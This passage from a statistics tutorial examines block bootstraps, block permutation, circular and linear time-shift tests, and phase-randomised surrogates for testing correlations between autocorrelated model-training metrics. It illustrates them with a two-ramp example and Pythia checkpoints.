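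The two-ramp example shows how the two procedures differ. Any resample that uses the same blocks for both ramps has a correlation of exactly 1, because the paired values are always equal. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 1 to 1, which correctly describes how the two metrics move together in this run. But the metrics are independent in Harris's sense, and the interval is no evidence against that, even though it is as far from zero as a correlation can be.

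Even for stationary series, the interval can only provide evidence against zero correlation, so an interval that includes zero is not evidence for independence. For example, if $x$ is standard normal and $y = x^2$, then $x$ determines $y$ completely, but their correlation is zero. Mehta and colleagues instead use the distance correlation, summed over several time lags, so their test can detect such relations.

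An interval from one run also depends on that run being typical. Ji and colleagues resample all their series in shared blocks of 8, 16 and 32 checkpoints, and they claim only that their intervals describe stability "within the observed training trajectory."

### Choosing the block length

Short blocks break up the dependence that they are meant to preserve, so they understate how much a statistic varies. Long blocks preserve it, but there are few of them and the estimate becomes erratic. Politis and White balance these two errors for the simplest statistic, the mean of one stationary series. Let $R(k)$ be the covariance between values $k$ steps apart, and define

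$$G=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}|k|R(k), \qquad g=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}R(k).$$

The circular bootstrap's estimate of the variance of the mean, multiplied by $n$, has a bias of about $-G/\ell$ and a variance of about $D\ell/n$, where $D=\tfrac{4}{3}g^2$. Its mean squared error is therefore about

$$\frac{G^2}{\ell^2}+\frac{D\ell}{n}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\ell$ to zero gives the best block length:

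$$\ell = \left(\frac{2G^2}{D}\right)^{1/3} n^{1/3}.$$

Under the cube-root rule, the best block length is proportional to the cube root of the series length, so a series has to be eight times as long for the best block length to double. The factor multiplying the cube root depends on the autocorrelation and can matter more than the cube root itself. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) sets this factor to 4 because that worked well in experiments. For 154 values, a factor of 4 gives blocks of 21.

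For an AR(1) series, the rule becomes

$$\ell=\left(\frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{2\phi}{1-\phi^2}\right)^2 n\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $\phi = 0.95$ and 154 checkpoints, this gives a block length of 44, so only three blocks fit in the run and a block permutation could never reach significance. But that length is best for estimating the mean of one metric, and the test here concerns the correlation between two. If the means and variances are known, the correlation is the average of the products $x_t y_t$. For two independent AR(1) series with the same coefficient, the autocorrelation of these products is multiplied by $\phi^2$, about 0.90, with each checkpoint of lag, and the rule gives 28. That allows five blocks, 120 orders and a minimum p-value of 0.008. Analysts who use this rule should therefore apply it to the products of the two centred series rather than to each series separately.

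Neither number is very trustworthy. The theory behind the rule assumes that $\ell$ is small compared with $\sqrt n$, which is about 12 for 154 checkpoints. The rule also minimises the error in an estimated variance, which is not the same as giving a permutation test the right false-positive rate.

In practice the autocorrelations are unknown, so Politis and White estimate them from the data. The analyst first finds the lag $\hat m$ beyond which the sample autocorrelations are negligible. The estimates of $G$ and $g$ give full weight to lags up to $\hat m$, then reduce the weight linearly to zero at $2\hat m$. The analyst then substitutes these estimates into the formula for $\ell$. The Python package arch implements this procedure with the later correction.

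Patton and colleagues tested this on simulated AR(1) series. With a coefficient of 0.7 and 200 values, the best block length for the circular bootstrap is 13, and the procedure chose 90% of that on average. Even so, the bootstrap's average estimate of the long-run variance was 8.2 when the true value was 11.1, which makes standard errors about 14% too small. With 800 values, the average estimate rose to 9.5. Checkpoint series are often shorter than 200 values and more strongly autocorrelated, so their intervals are likely to be too narrow by more than 14%. A trend makes the problem worse because it keeps the sample autocorrelations high at long lags. The procedure treats this as long memory and returns blocks that cover much of the run.

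A simpler approach is to make the blocks longer than the *integrated autocorrelation time*, $1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho(k)$, which is roughly the number of consecutive values that carry as much information about the mean as one independent value. Dahal, Abdelfattah and Rahimi (2026) did this in *Does Anchor Selection Matter in 4D Gaussian Streaming?*, which compares methods for reconstructing moving scenes from video. Image quality had an autocorrelation time of about 6 frames in one scene and 47 in another, so they used blocks of 15 and 50 frames and resampled the same frames for every method. The 50-frame blocks are barely longer than the autocorrelation time of 47, although the paper describes both lengths as safely above it. It is more reassuring that their conclusions were the same for block lengths from 10 to 50.

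For an AR(1) metric with a coefficient of 0.95, the integrated autocorrelation time is 39 checkpoints. For the products of two such metrics it is 19.5, which reduces the effective sample size from 154 to 8. Blocks two or three times as long as 19.5 checkpoints would leave two or three blocks in the run. Overlapping blocks do not fix this shortage. A circular bootstrap that draws four blocks from 148 starting points has hundreds of millions of possible resamples, so its p-values can look very precise, but the run still has only about eight observations' worth of information.

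### Blocks in a series with a trend

Suppose the two ramps each have 144 checkpoints, cut into nine blocks of 16. After the blocks of $y$ are shuffled, $y$ still rises within each block, and so does the stretch of $x$ opposite it. This shared rise adds only about 0.01 to the correlation, because most of the variation in a ramp is between blocks. The rest of the correlation depends on the order of the nine block averages. The correlation between the numbers 1 to 9 and a random reordering of them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt 8$, or 0.354. Differences between blocks account for 98.8% of the variance, so the correlation between the two ramps after shuffling has a standard deviation of about 0.35.

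This is more than four times the 0.08 that free shuffling gives, but the observed correlation is 1, and only the original order, out of 362,880, reaches it. With 999 reorderings, the test rejects with a p-value of about 0.001. It still rejects with four blocks of 36, where the p-value is about 0.042.

The blocks of a ramp are not exchangeable, because the first has the lowest values and the last has the highest in every training run. Block permutation allows for dependence between neighbouring checkpoints, but like free shuffling, it treats a trend as an arrangement that would be very unlikely if the order of the blocks were random.

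Using blocks reduces false positives when the trend is weak. In the earlier example of two noisy metrics whose linear trends account for a quarter of their variance, shuffling nine blocks gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The rejection rate falls from about 90% to just under 60%, which is still far above 5%.

### Uneven spacing and artificial joins

Blocks of eight checkpoints can cover different amounts of training. In Pythia, the first eight checkpoints run from step 0 to step 64, the next eight from step 128 to step 5,000, and every later block covers 7,000 steps. Shuffling one metric's blocks can pair its values from the first 64 steps with another metric's values from a 7,000-step block near the end of training. Even if the metric had no trend, these blocks would not be exchangeable, because values one step apart are usually much more alike than values 1,000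 steps apart.

Blocks that span the same number of training steps do not all contain the same number of checkpoints. A first block of 8,000 steps would contain 18 checkpoints and the next only eight, so the two could not be swapped. The simplest solution is to drop the ten early checkpoints, which leaves 144, or nine blocks of 16.

Joins between blocks cause a separate problem when the statistic uses changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose two unrelated metrics each rise by 1 per checkpoint on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each change, so their changes are uncorrelated. If an analyst resamples the levels of both metrics in the same nine blocks and only then calculates the changes, eight of the 143 changes cross a join. At each join, both metrics jump together, typically by around 50. These eight jumps outweigh the other 135 changes and produce a correlation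 of about 0.98 between the two sets of changes.

To prevent any change from spanning a join between blocks, the analyst should calculate the changes from the original series and then resample blocks of changes, as Ji and colleagues do. Likewise, for any statistic that combines several neighbouring values, such as a correlation between one metric and the previous value of another, the analyst should first form the groups of neighbouring values and then resample blocks of those groups. If a checkpoint is missing or excluded, as with the mislabelled step 116,000 in Pythia-1B, the analyst should leave out the changes into and out of it, because a change from step 115,000 to step 117,000 would cover twice as much training as the others.

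## Shifting one series in time against the other

Each join between two blocks breaks the series. An analyst can avoid most of these breaks by keeping $y$ whole and shifting it in time against $x$, so that $x$ at step 60,000 is paired with $y$ at, say, step 75,000. The shifted series keeps its autocorrelation, plateaus and sudden jumps, and loses only its alignment with $x$. If the real alignment gives a stronger association than nearly all the shifted ones, the two series probably share something that happens at matching times.

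Sliding $y$ along $x$ leaves one end of $y$ with no values of $x$ opposite it. A *circular shift* wraps that end round to the other side. A *linear shift* compares only a central segment of $x$ with equally long segments of $y$, so nothing needs wrapping. The two methods look almost the same in code, but they have different null hypotheses and give opposite results in the two-ramp example.

### Circular shifts

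Rotating the series (1, 2, 3, 4) one step at a time gives (2, 3, 4, 1), (3, 4, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 2, 3). Counting the original order, a series of $n$ checkpoints has $n$ rotations, so the analyst can try them all and report the fraction whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. With 154 checkpoints, the smallest possible p-value is 1/154, or 0.0065. No component of Pythia-1B could therefore pass a Bonferroni correction for 144 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.00035. Drawing 999 random shifts doesn't help, because they only repeat the same 153 shifts.

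Combining two rotations gives another rotation, so the rotations form a group. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the method as a permutation test that uses only a small subgroup of all permutations. By Hemerik and Goeman's condition, the test is exact if the two series are independent and $y$ has the same joint distribution in every rotation.

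A series can be stationary and still not meet this condition. In a stationary AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.95, neighbouring values typically differ by about 0.32 standard deviations. The first and last of 154 values are practically independent and typically differ by 1.41 standard deviations, so a rotated series contains one jump more than four times the usual size, where the original end meets the original beginning. *Rigorous and flexible statistical tests for correlations* (Yuan, 2023) describes a case that does meet the condition: a periodic series that starts at a random point in its cycle and contains a whole number of cycles. Its last value leads into its first just as any other value leads into the next, but few training metrics behave this way.

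The single jump that a circular shift creates may do little harm. By the same approximation as for blocks, circular shifts of two such AR(1) series give correlations whose spread is about 3% too narrow, compared with 29% for blocks of 16. Analysts can reduce the jump by trimming the series until its beginning and end look alike. But Yuan shows that trimming can fail even for stationary series, for example when noise hides the cycle that the trimmed length should match. Trimming doesn't work for a metric that rises throughout training, because no stretch near the end resembles one near the beginning.

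Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* that the usual randomisation procedures for tests on brain recordings are not interchangeable, because each encodes a different null hypothesis. They list circular shifting among the procedures that can bias significance.

Liang and colleagues work out how far a circular-shift test can go wrong when both series are stationary. Let $\beta_x(\tau)$ and $\beta_y(\tau)$ measure how much the part of each series before a gap of $\tau$ checkpoints still depends on the part after it. Let $\gamma(\tau)$ be the most that the statistic can change when someone replaces $\tau$ consecutive values in each series. They make the test slightly stricter by also counting shifts whose statistic falls short of the real one by no more than a small margin $\varepsilon$.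 For independent series, the p-value then satisfies

$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha+2\beta_x(\tau)+2\beta_y(\tau)$$

for any $\tau$ with $4\gamma(\tau)\le\varepsilon$. The gap must therefore be long enough for the dependence to fade but short enough that replacing that many values barely matters.

A long recording may allow such a gap, but a typical training run does not. With a coefficient of 0.95, the autocorrelation takes 59 checkpoints to fall below 0.05, and any useful correlation measure is sensitive to replacing 59 of 154 values. The ordinary correlation doesn't strictly meet the stability condition at any length, because one extreme pair of values can bring it close to 1. Liang and colleagues still use it in their experiments, where circular shifts work well for daily stock returns but fail badly for stock prices, which wander and trend.

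### A rotated ramp

In the two-ramp example, the correlation after a circular shift has a simple formula. Scale both ramps to run from 0 to 1 and rotate $y$ by a fraction $s$ of its length. Over a fraction $1-s$ of the run, $y$ is now higher than $x$ by $s$. Over the remaining fraction $s$, it is lower by $1-s$. The average squared gap is

$$s^2(1-s)+(1-s)^2 s=s(1-s).$$

Each ramp has a variance of 1/12. For two series with equal means and variances, the correlation is 1 minus the average squared gap divided by twice the variance, so

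$$r=1-6s(1-s).$$

This correlation equals 1 only when there is no shift. Moving $y$ by one checkpoint out of 154 lowers it to 0.96, and moving $y$ halfway round lowers it to −0.5. The unshifted pair always has the highest correlation, so the p-value is always 1/154, the smallest possible.

A rotated ramp climbs to its maximum, drops to its minimum and climbs again, which no training run in the example does. The test therefore rejects only because the rotations of a ramp are not all equally likely.

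### The linear shift test

Harris's test never joins the end of a series to its beginning. For two series of $n$ checkpoints, it works as follows.

1. Choose a maximum shift $N$ and keep only the central segment of $x$, leaving out $N$ values at each end. The segment has $n-2N$ values.
2. Compute its association $V_0$ with the values of $y$ at the same checkpoints.
3. Slide along $y$ and compute the association $V_s$ between the same segment of $x$ and the segment of $y$ that starts $s$ checkpoints later, for every $s$ from $-N$ to $N$.
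4. Let the rank of $V_0$ be the number of these $2N+1$ associations that are at least as large as $V_0$, including $V_0$ itself.

Harris proves that if the two series are independent and $y$ is stationary, then

$$P(\text{rank}\le M)\le\frac{M}{N+1}.$$

The analyst can therefore use $\text{rank}/(N+1)$ as a p-value. The measure of association can be anything chosen in advance, including a rank correlation or the error of a model that predicts one series from the other. The theorem does not restrict $x$, which may trend, jump or follow a schedule. It makes sense to shift whichever metric is closer to stationary, as long as the analyst decides this before seeing the results.

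The proof starts with the sequence of associations produced by sliding along $y$, which is stationary because $y$ is stationary and independent of $x$. A position in this sequence is a local maximum if at most $M$ values within $N$ steps of it, counting its own, are at least as large as its value. Any $N+1$ consecutive positions contain at most $M$ local maxima. If they contained $M+1$, the smallest would have the other $M$ within $N$ steps of it, all at least as large. Counting its own, that makes at least $M+1$ such values, so it could not be a local maximum.

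Under stationarity, every position has the same probability $q$ of being a local maximum, so $N+1$ consecutive positions contain $(N+1)q$ local maxima on average. This average cannot exceed $M$, so $q\le M/(N+1)$. Offset zero is one of these positions, and it is a local maximum exactly when the rank of $V_0$ is at most $M$.

The divisor is $N+1$, even though there are $2N+1$ offsets, because the real alignment is not interchangeable with the others. It always sits in the middle of the range, and linear shifts, unlike rotations, don't form a group, since two long shifts in succession can run off the end of the data. Suppose the associations are zero except for a spike every 20 positions, each higher than the last. With $N=19$, every spike is the largest value within 19 steps on either side, so one position in 20 ranks first, although each is compared with 38 others. Harris turns sequences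 of this kind into stationary ones by repeating them from a random starting point, and shows that no smaller bound holds for all stationary series.

Harris also gives an approximate version, which divides by $2N+1$ and becomes valid as $N$ grows with the segment length fixed. It rejects more readily, but Harris doubts that the gain is worth the risk of false positives.

### With 154 checkpoints

For a test at the 5% level, the smallest workable $N$ is 19. The central segment then has $154-38=116$ checkpoints, and there are 39 offsets. First place gives a p-value of 0.05, and second place gives 0.10. The approximate version also requires first place, because $0.05\times39$ is less than 2.

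Stricter thresholds need longer runs. A threshold of 0.01 requires $N$ to be at least 99 and the run to have more than 198 checkpoints. A Bonferroni correction for the 144 components of Pythia-1B requires $N=2{,}879$ and more than 5,758 checkpoints. This severely limits interpretability studies, which usually test many components at once.

A given shift should also cover the same amount of training throughout the series. Without Pythia's ten unevenly spaced early checkpoints, the central segment has 106 checkpoints, and a shift of 19 always means 19,000 steps. Interpolating a value for the mislabelled checkpoint at step 116,000 from its neighbours is safer than deleting it, because deletion would move everything after it by 1,000 steps.

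The test never uses $x$ outside the central segment, so if one of the two metrics takes a lot of compute to measure, the analyst can make it $x$ and skip measuring it at the first and last 19 checkpoints.

### Straight trends and bent ones

If $x$ and $y$ are both straight ramps, every segment of $y$ is a straight line with the same slope. All 39 correlations are exactly 1, so they tie. $V_0$ has rank 39, and the test does not reject. (Rounding errors on a computer can break these ties at random, so the analyst should treat nearly equal values as equal.)

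The theorem does not seem to cover this case, because a ramp is not stationary. But the proof requires only that the sequence of associations be stationary. Suppose that $y_t=bt+e_t$, where $e$ is stationary noise. Shifting $y$ by $s$ gives

$$y_{t+s}=bs+bt+e_{t+s}.$$

The term $bs$ is the same for the whole segment, and adding a constant does not change a correlation. The shift therefore changes only the noise, so the correlations form a stationary sequence and the guarantee holds. In the earlier example of two noisy metrics with weak linear trends, shuffling nine blocks still rejects in just under 60% of cases. The linear shift test rejects in at most 5% and does not require estimating or removing the trend.

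This protection depends on the trend being straight. Suppose two metrics follow the same S-shaped curve in every run, rising quickly around checkpoint 77. They are independent by Harris's definition, but their correlation is 1 at offset zero and lower at every other offset, where the bends don't line up, so the test rejects every time. Abrupt improvements are common in training, and the test will indicate a relationship between two metrics that always improve at the same point, even if they are independent.

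### A simulated example

Harris demonstrated the test on two-state series of 300 values, extending the simulation in which a series jumps to a random state with probability 0.1 at each step. In the dependent version, both series also jumped together to the same random state with probability 0.1 at each step. Harris used $N=19$, which leaves segments of 262 values, and measured association by the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is large when the series tend to be in the same state.

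The test rejected independence in 10 of 1,000 independent pairs and in 869 of 1,000 dependent pairs. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for tables of counts, rejected independence in most of the independent pairs because it treats the 300 values as separate observations.

Ten rejections in 1,000 is well below the permitted 50. The association between two unrelated smooth series changes gradually as one slides past the other, so it seldom peaks exactly at zero offset. Often it rises or falls across the whole range of offsets. In that case, 19 offsets on one side give a stronger association than the real alignment, which gives a rank of 20 and a p-value of 1.

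The same smoothness can also make the test miss a real relation. If both metrics change slowly, their correlation at an offset of one checkpoint is almost as high as at zero, so a little noise can move the peak away from zero. With $N=19$, moving it by one checkpoint is enough to make the result non-significant. Harris notes that removing some of the autocorrelation beforehand may increase the test's power, though the false-positive guarantee holds without it.

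### The truncated time-shift test

Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently developed an equivalent test. They call $N$ the truncation radius $r$ and report $u=B/(r+1)$, where $B$ is the rank. They also proved the bound directly for finite-length series, while Harris works with sequences that are infinite in both directions.

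The bound also limits the error of Harris's approximate version, which treats the proportion $B/(2r+1)$ as a p-value. This proportion is always more than half of $u$, so if the shifted series is stationary, the false-positive rate is less than double the intended level.

Yuan and Shou warn that many applied studies use variations on this procedure, which can remove its protection against false positives. Some researchers leave out the smallest shifts because a series moved by one or two steps is still almost aligned. Yuan constructed two independent stationary series for which this raises the false-positive rate to 43% at a nominal 5% level. Both series alternate between high and low values, with noise that is weaker in some long stretches than in others. When the quieter stretches happen to coincide, the correlation is strong at zero shift and at many nearby shifts. Yuan excludes shifts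 up to 450 steps and keeps those from 451 to 500, which pair the quiet stretches of one series with the noisy stretches of the other. The real alignment then looks exceptional only because the shifts with similarly strong correlations have been excluded. Liang and colleagues also consider excluding near-aligned shifts, and leave open whether any comparable guarantee would still hold.

Yuan and Shou note that power at the 5% level peaks when the radius is one below a multiple of 20, such as 19, 39 or 59. A radius between 20 and 38 still requires first place but leaves a shorter segment. In one set of simulations with linear dependence, a radius of 19 had more power than 79 whenever the series had 325 values or fewer, which suggests that 19 is a sensible choice for most checkpoint series. Because their test assumes so little, it generally had less power than its rivals in these linear simulations.

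Delays cause a more serious loss of power. If a change in a model's internals shows up in its accuracy two checkpoints later, the correlation peaks at an offset of two, and the test may find nothing. The analyst can shift one series by two checkpoints before testing, but must choose this delay from theory or from a different run, because choosing the delay with the highest correlation in the same data guarantees that the real alignment looks good.

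If the delay is uncertain, the analyst can test several and apply a Bonferroni correction. In simulations of 400 values with a true delay of two, Yuan and Shou tested delays from zero to four with a radius of 99 and detected the relation 88% of the time. Testing a single delay of zero or four usually missed it. But a radius of 99 is impossible with 154 checkpoints. Testing only three delays requires a radius of 59, which leaves at most 36 checkpoints in the segment.

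Losing data at the ends matters less when one series is much longer than the other. Yuan and Shou tested whether the ends of ice ages over the past two million years depend on the Earth's orbit. Orbital models supplied values from 12 million years ago to 10 million years in the future, so they could make 20,000 shifts without shortening the ice-age record. They found a dependence on the tilt of the Earth's axis, but not on the two other orbital cycles. In a training run, neither metric extends beyond the other, since both start and stop with the run.

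### Testing a single moment

A researcher may also want to know whether two metrics both changed at a particular step, such as 60,000. Liang and colleagues study this question because astronomers face it when two detectors register a signal at the same time. They combine the evidence from both series at checkpoint $t$, for example by adding the two changes, and then compute the same quantity for every pair of checkpoints $i$ and $j$, taking $x$ at $i$ and $y$ at $j$. The p-value is the fraction of pairs whose evidence is at least as strong as that at $t$.

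If both series are stationary and independent, and the evidence uses one value from each series, then

$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha\left(\frac{n}{\min(t,\,n+1-t)}\right)^2.$$

For a moment in the middle of the run, the bound on the false-positive rate is about $4\alpha$. This is the two-dimensional counterpart of Harris's result for the linear shift test, in which only one series moves and using all $2N+1$ offsets inflates the rate by a factor of up to 2. Here both series move, and the factor is squared. Liang and colleagues show that this inflation can occur for small $\alpha$, so a guaranteed 5% level in the middle of the run requires a p-value of 0.0125 or less.

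The guarantee weakens quickly towards the ends of the run. A tenth of the way through, the factor is about 100. The analyst must also choose the moment in advance. Searching all 154 checkpoints with a Bonferroni correction gives a bound of about 500 times the intended level, which provides no guarantee.

Liang and colleagues prove another bound that does not depend on $t$, but it requires the dependence within each series to fade. For a gap of $\tau$ checkpoints, this bound on the false-positive rate includes an added term of at least $4\tau/n$. With a gap of 59, a run would need at least 23,600 checkpoints to bring this term down to 0.01. Actual false-positive rates may be much closer to nominal than these worst-case bounds, as they were in the middle of the series in their simulations.

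### Circular shifts in a 20-epoch window

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, used circular shifts on training curves. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it again from the same initial parameters, each changed by at most $10^{-8}$. At a high learning rate, such differences grow exponentially. They wanted to know when the test accuracies of the two runs stop moving together.

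They slid a window of 20 epochs along both accuracy curves, removed the linear trend from each curve within the window, and correlated the residuals. For each window they made 250 random non-zero circular shifts of one segment and took the middle 95% of the resulting correlations as the null range. They called a window decorrelated if the real correlation fell inside this range, an ordinary correlation test gave a p-value above 0.05, and the correlation was between −0.5 and 0.5. The decorrelation time is the centre of the earliest such window, which was epoch 20 in their example.

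A window of 20 has only 19 distinct non-zero rotations, so the 250 shifts repeat each one about 13 times, which is about 5% of the draws. Cutting 2.5% from each end removes only some copies of the lowest and highest correlations, so the null range nearly always runs from the lowest of the 19 correlations to the highest. If all 20 rotations, including the unshifted one, were equally likely, the real correlation would fall outside this range 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

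The limit of 0.5 has no effect. With 20 points, the ordinary test gives a p-value below 0.05 whenever the correlation is further than 0.44 from zero, so any window that satisfies the p-value condition also satisfies the limit. This test treats the 20 epochs as independent, and only the null range in the procedure accounts for autocorrelation.

Subtracting a straight line from a series leaves any curvature in place. If accuracy rises quickly and then levels off within a window, what remains is an arch. Two such arches match best when neither is shifted, so two unrelated runs that learn at the same pace could look correlated.

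A larger concern is that Jiménez-González and colleagues treat a lack of significance as evidence that the runs have separated. Twenty autocorrelated values contain little information, so the test can easily miss a moderate correlation. The procedure also stops at the first window without a significant correlation, so one chance dip can end the search too soon. They acknowledge that accuracy is a crude guide to whether two networks have diverged, and use it mainly to check another estimate, based on the distance between compressed versions of the two networks' parameters. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.69 across initial conditions. This suggests that the accuracy-based times are informative, even though the shifts used to obtain them do not provide a test at the 5% level.

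## Surrogates that keep the power spectrum

Fourier analysis splits a series into waves, each with a strength and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). The *power spectrum* lists how much of the variance each wave contributes. A circular shift moves all the waves together and leaves the power spectrum unchanged, but a series of 154 checkpoints has only 153 such shifts. Phase randomisation moves each wave by its own random amount, so the analyst can make any number of surrogates.

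James Theiler and four colleagues popularised the method in nonlinear physics in 1992. Physicists had algorithms for detecting chaos in irregular records, but ordinary autocorrelation could cause false detections. Theiler, Linsay and Rubin (1993) explain in *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* that one can dismiss a finding of chaos as an artefact if the algorithm also finds chaos in random series with the same autocorrelation. Climate scientists' problem is closer to that of checkpoint studies because they correlate pairs of autocorrelated series. A version of the method first published in 1997 tests such correlations, and Ebisuzaki (2000) provides a program for it.

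In a stationary linear Gaussian series, such as an AR(1) series, each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus normally distributed noise. The mean, variance and autocorrelation completely describe such a series. The power spectrum contains the same information as the autocovariance (the autocorrelation multiplied by the variance), because each is the Fourier transform of the other. An analyst who keeps the mean and the spectrum can therefore randomise everything else.

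### Drawing new phases

To make a surrogate of a series $y$ with $n$ evenly spaced values:

1. Compute the Fourier transform $Y_k=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}y_t e^{-2\pi i kt/n}$ for $k=0,\dots,n-1$. The magnitude of $Y_k$ gives the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles over the run, and its angle gives the phase.
2. For each $k$ between 0 and $n/2$, draw an angle $\varphi_k$ at random between 0 and $2\pi$ and multiply $Y_k$ by $e^{i\varphi_k}$.
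3. Multiply the matching term $Y_{n-k}$ by $e^{-i\varphi_k}$. Without this symmetry, the surrogate would contain complex numbers.
4. Leave $Y_0$ alone, because it sets the mean. If $n$ is even, leave $Y_{n/2}$ alone too.
5. Apply the inverse Fourier transform.

For 154 checkpoints there are 76 angles to draw. The symmetry is easy to get wrong. In *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, Prichard and Theiler (1994) note that the pseudocode in an earlier publication by Theiler and others was incorrect.

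The series 1, 2, 3, 4 is short enough to work out by hand. For $t=0,1,2,3$ it equals

$$y_t = 2.5+\sqrt2\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2}+\frac{3\pi}{4}\right)-\frac12(-1)^t .$$

Only the cosine has a phase to change. Replacing $3\pi/4$ with 0 gives the surrogate 3.41, 3, 0.59, 3. It has the same mean and variance as the original, and the same autocorrelation if one treats each series as a loop in which the first value follows the last. But it does not keep the original set of values, because 3 now occurs twice and 0.59 is below the original minimum.

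### What happens to the correlation

Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of the variance of $x$ and $y$ in wave $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be the difference between the two phases. Ignoring the wave at $k=n/2$, which is usually negligible, the correlation is

$$r=\sum_{k}\sqrt{p_kq_k}\,\cos\delta_k .$$

Two series correlate strongly if they have their variance in the same waves and those waves line up. Randomising the phases of $y$ makes every $\delta_k$ uniform, so the surrogate correlations average zero and have variance

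$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\frac12\sum_k p_kq_k .$$

Correlations from phase-randomised surrogates have the same variance as those from all circular shifts, so phase randomisation has the same slight error with stationary AR(1) series. It avoids the minimum p-value of circular shifts because a study can draw as many surrogates as a Bonferroni correction requires.

Since $r$ depends only on the differences between phases, it makes no difference which series the analyst randomises. The choice can matter for other statistics, such as Spearman's correlation. *Prudence in estimating coherence between planetary, solar and climate oscillations* (2015) describes a variant for coherence (a measure of correlation at each frequency) that randomises each series in turn and takes the larger of the two results.

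Ebisuzaki's program includes an example with two random series of 64 values. Their correlation is 0.079, and 52% of 50,000 surrogates have a correlation further from zero. The threshold at the 1% level is 0.305, close to the usual 0.32 for 64 independent observations. When there is little autocorrelation to correct for, the method gives roughly the same result as the standard test.

### One set of phases or two

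If the analyst randomises only $y$, the null hypothesis is that $x$ and $y$ are independent and that $y$ is a stationary linear Gaussian series. $x$ can be any kind of series. Phase rotations form a group, so by Hemerik and Goeman's condition the test is exact if the rotations leave the joint distribution of $y$ unchanged. This holds for a Gaussian series that is stationary around a loop, and approximately for a long stationary Gaussian series with two ends. A small p-value may mean that the metrics are related, or that $y$ has a trend, jumps or some other feature that a stationary linear Gaussian series would not have.

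Prichard and Theiler's method has a different null hypothesis. They add the same random angle to wave $k$ in every series. The linear relation between two series at that frequency depends on

$$X_k^{*}Y_k=|X_k|\,|Y_k|\,e^{i(\theta_k-\phi_k)},$$

where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and $\phi_k$ and $\theta_k$ are the phases of $x$ and $y$. Adding the same angle to both phases leaves their difference unchanged, so every surrogate pair has the same correlation as the real pair. The null hypothesis is that the two series together form one stationary linear Gaussian process, however strongly they correlate. The test can detect only nonlinear structure.

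Prichard and Theiler applied it to 16 channels of electrical activity recorded from a volunteer's scalp. A measure of the signal's complexity was significantly lower in the recording than in the surrogates, but in some cases by only a few percent. They called the difference significant but not substantial. If a checkpoint study tested an ordinary correlation with these surrogates, every surrogate would have the same correlation as the data, and the p-value would be 1. Software that randomises several series at once may give them all the same phases by default, so the analyst should check that each series gets its own.

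### 19 or 39 surrogates

In *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz recommend using $1/\alpha-1$ surrogates for a one-sided test at level $\alpha$ and rejecting the null hypothesis if the real statistic is more extreme than all of them. At the 5% level this means 19 surrogates, because the real series then has one chance in 20 of ranking first if the null hypothesis is true. A two-sided test rejects if the real value is either the highest or the lowest, so it needs $2/\alpha-1$ surrogates, or 39 at the 5% level. An analyst who uses the absolute value of the correlation needs only 19, since only large values count against the null hypothesis. These are minimums, and more surrogates usually increase the test's power.

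Schreiber and Schmitz advise against the common shortcut of counting how many standard deviations separate the real statistic from the surrogate mean, because this assumes the null distribution is normal. *A statistically robust framework for detecting and classifying hysteresis patterns* (2026), which applies phase randomisation to loops in astronomical data, found that the null distribution had two peaks for some series and one for others, depending on their spectra.

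### The two-ramp example

The Fourier transform treats a ramp as one tooth of an endless sawtooth. Wave $k$ then has a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, so the slowest wave has 61%, the next 15% and the third 7%. If both metrics are ramps, the variance of the surrogate correlations is

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{36}{\pi^4k^4}=\frac{18}{\pi^4}\cdot\frac{\pi^4}{90}=0.2,$$

and their standard deviation is about 0.45. This is more than five times the 0.08 from free shuffling, and wider than the 0.35 from shuffling blocks of 16. A correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

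The real correlation of 1 still exceeds the surrogate correlations, because a surrogate can reach 1 only if all 76 phases are unchanged. With 999 surrogates, the p-value is 0.001. The standard-deviation shortcut would instead give a two-sided p-value of about 0.025 under a normal distribution, because 1 is only 2.2 standard deviations from zero.

The test rejects because a ramp isn't a stationary series. A ramp's surrogates rise and fall and end near where they began, while the metrics in the example rise from start to finish in every run. The spectrum shows that most of the variance is in slow waves, but the phases determine whether those waves add up to a steady rise.

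In the earlier example of two noisy metrics whose linear trends account for a quarter of their variance, phase randomisation rejects about half the time, which is slightly better than block shuffling but far worse than the linear shift test.

### Keeping the values as well

A phase-randomised surrogate is a sum of many unrelated waves, so its values tend towards a normal distribution. A surrogate of an accuracy series can therefore exceed 100%, and a surrogate of a metric that plateaus for most of the run will not have that plateau.

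The *amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform*, which Theiler and colleagues also proposed in 1992, addresses the first of these problems. The analyst replaces the values of $y$ with normally distributed numbers in the same rank order, randomises the phases, and then puts the original values back in the rank order of the result. The broader null hypothesis is now that $y$ is some increasing function of a stationary linear Gaussian series.

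The conversion to normally distributed numbers is imperfect in a finite sample. The errors act like added noise, which makes the spectrum too flat and the surrogates too rough, especially if the series is short and strongly autocorrelated. Schreiber and Schmitz found a clear distortion even in 4,096 measurements of a patient's breathing. They had earlier developed an iterated version, IAAFT, which works as follows.

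1. Store the strength of every wave in $y$, and a sorted list of the values of $y$.
2. Shuffle $y$.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the shuffled series, replace the strengths with the stored ones, keep the current phases and transform back. The series now has the right spectrum but the wrong values.
4. Replace the smallest value with the smallest stored value, the next smallest with the next, and so on. The series now has the right values, but its spectrum is slightly wrong again.
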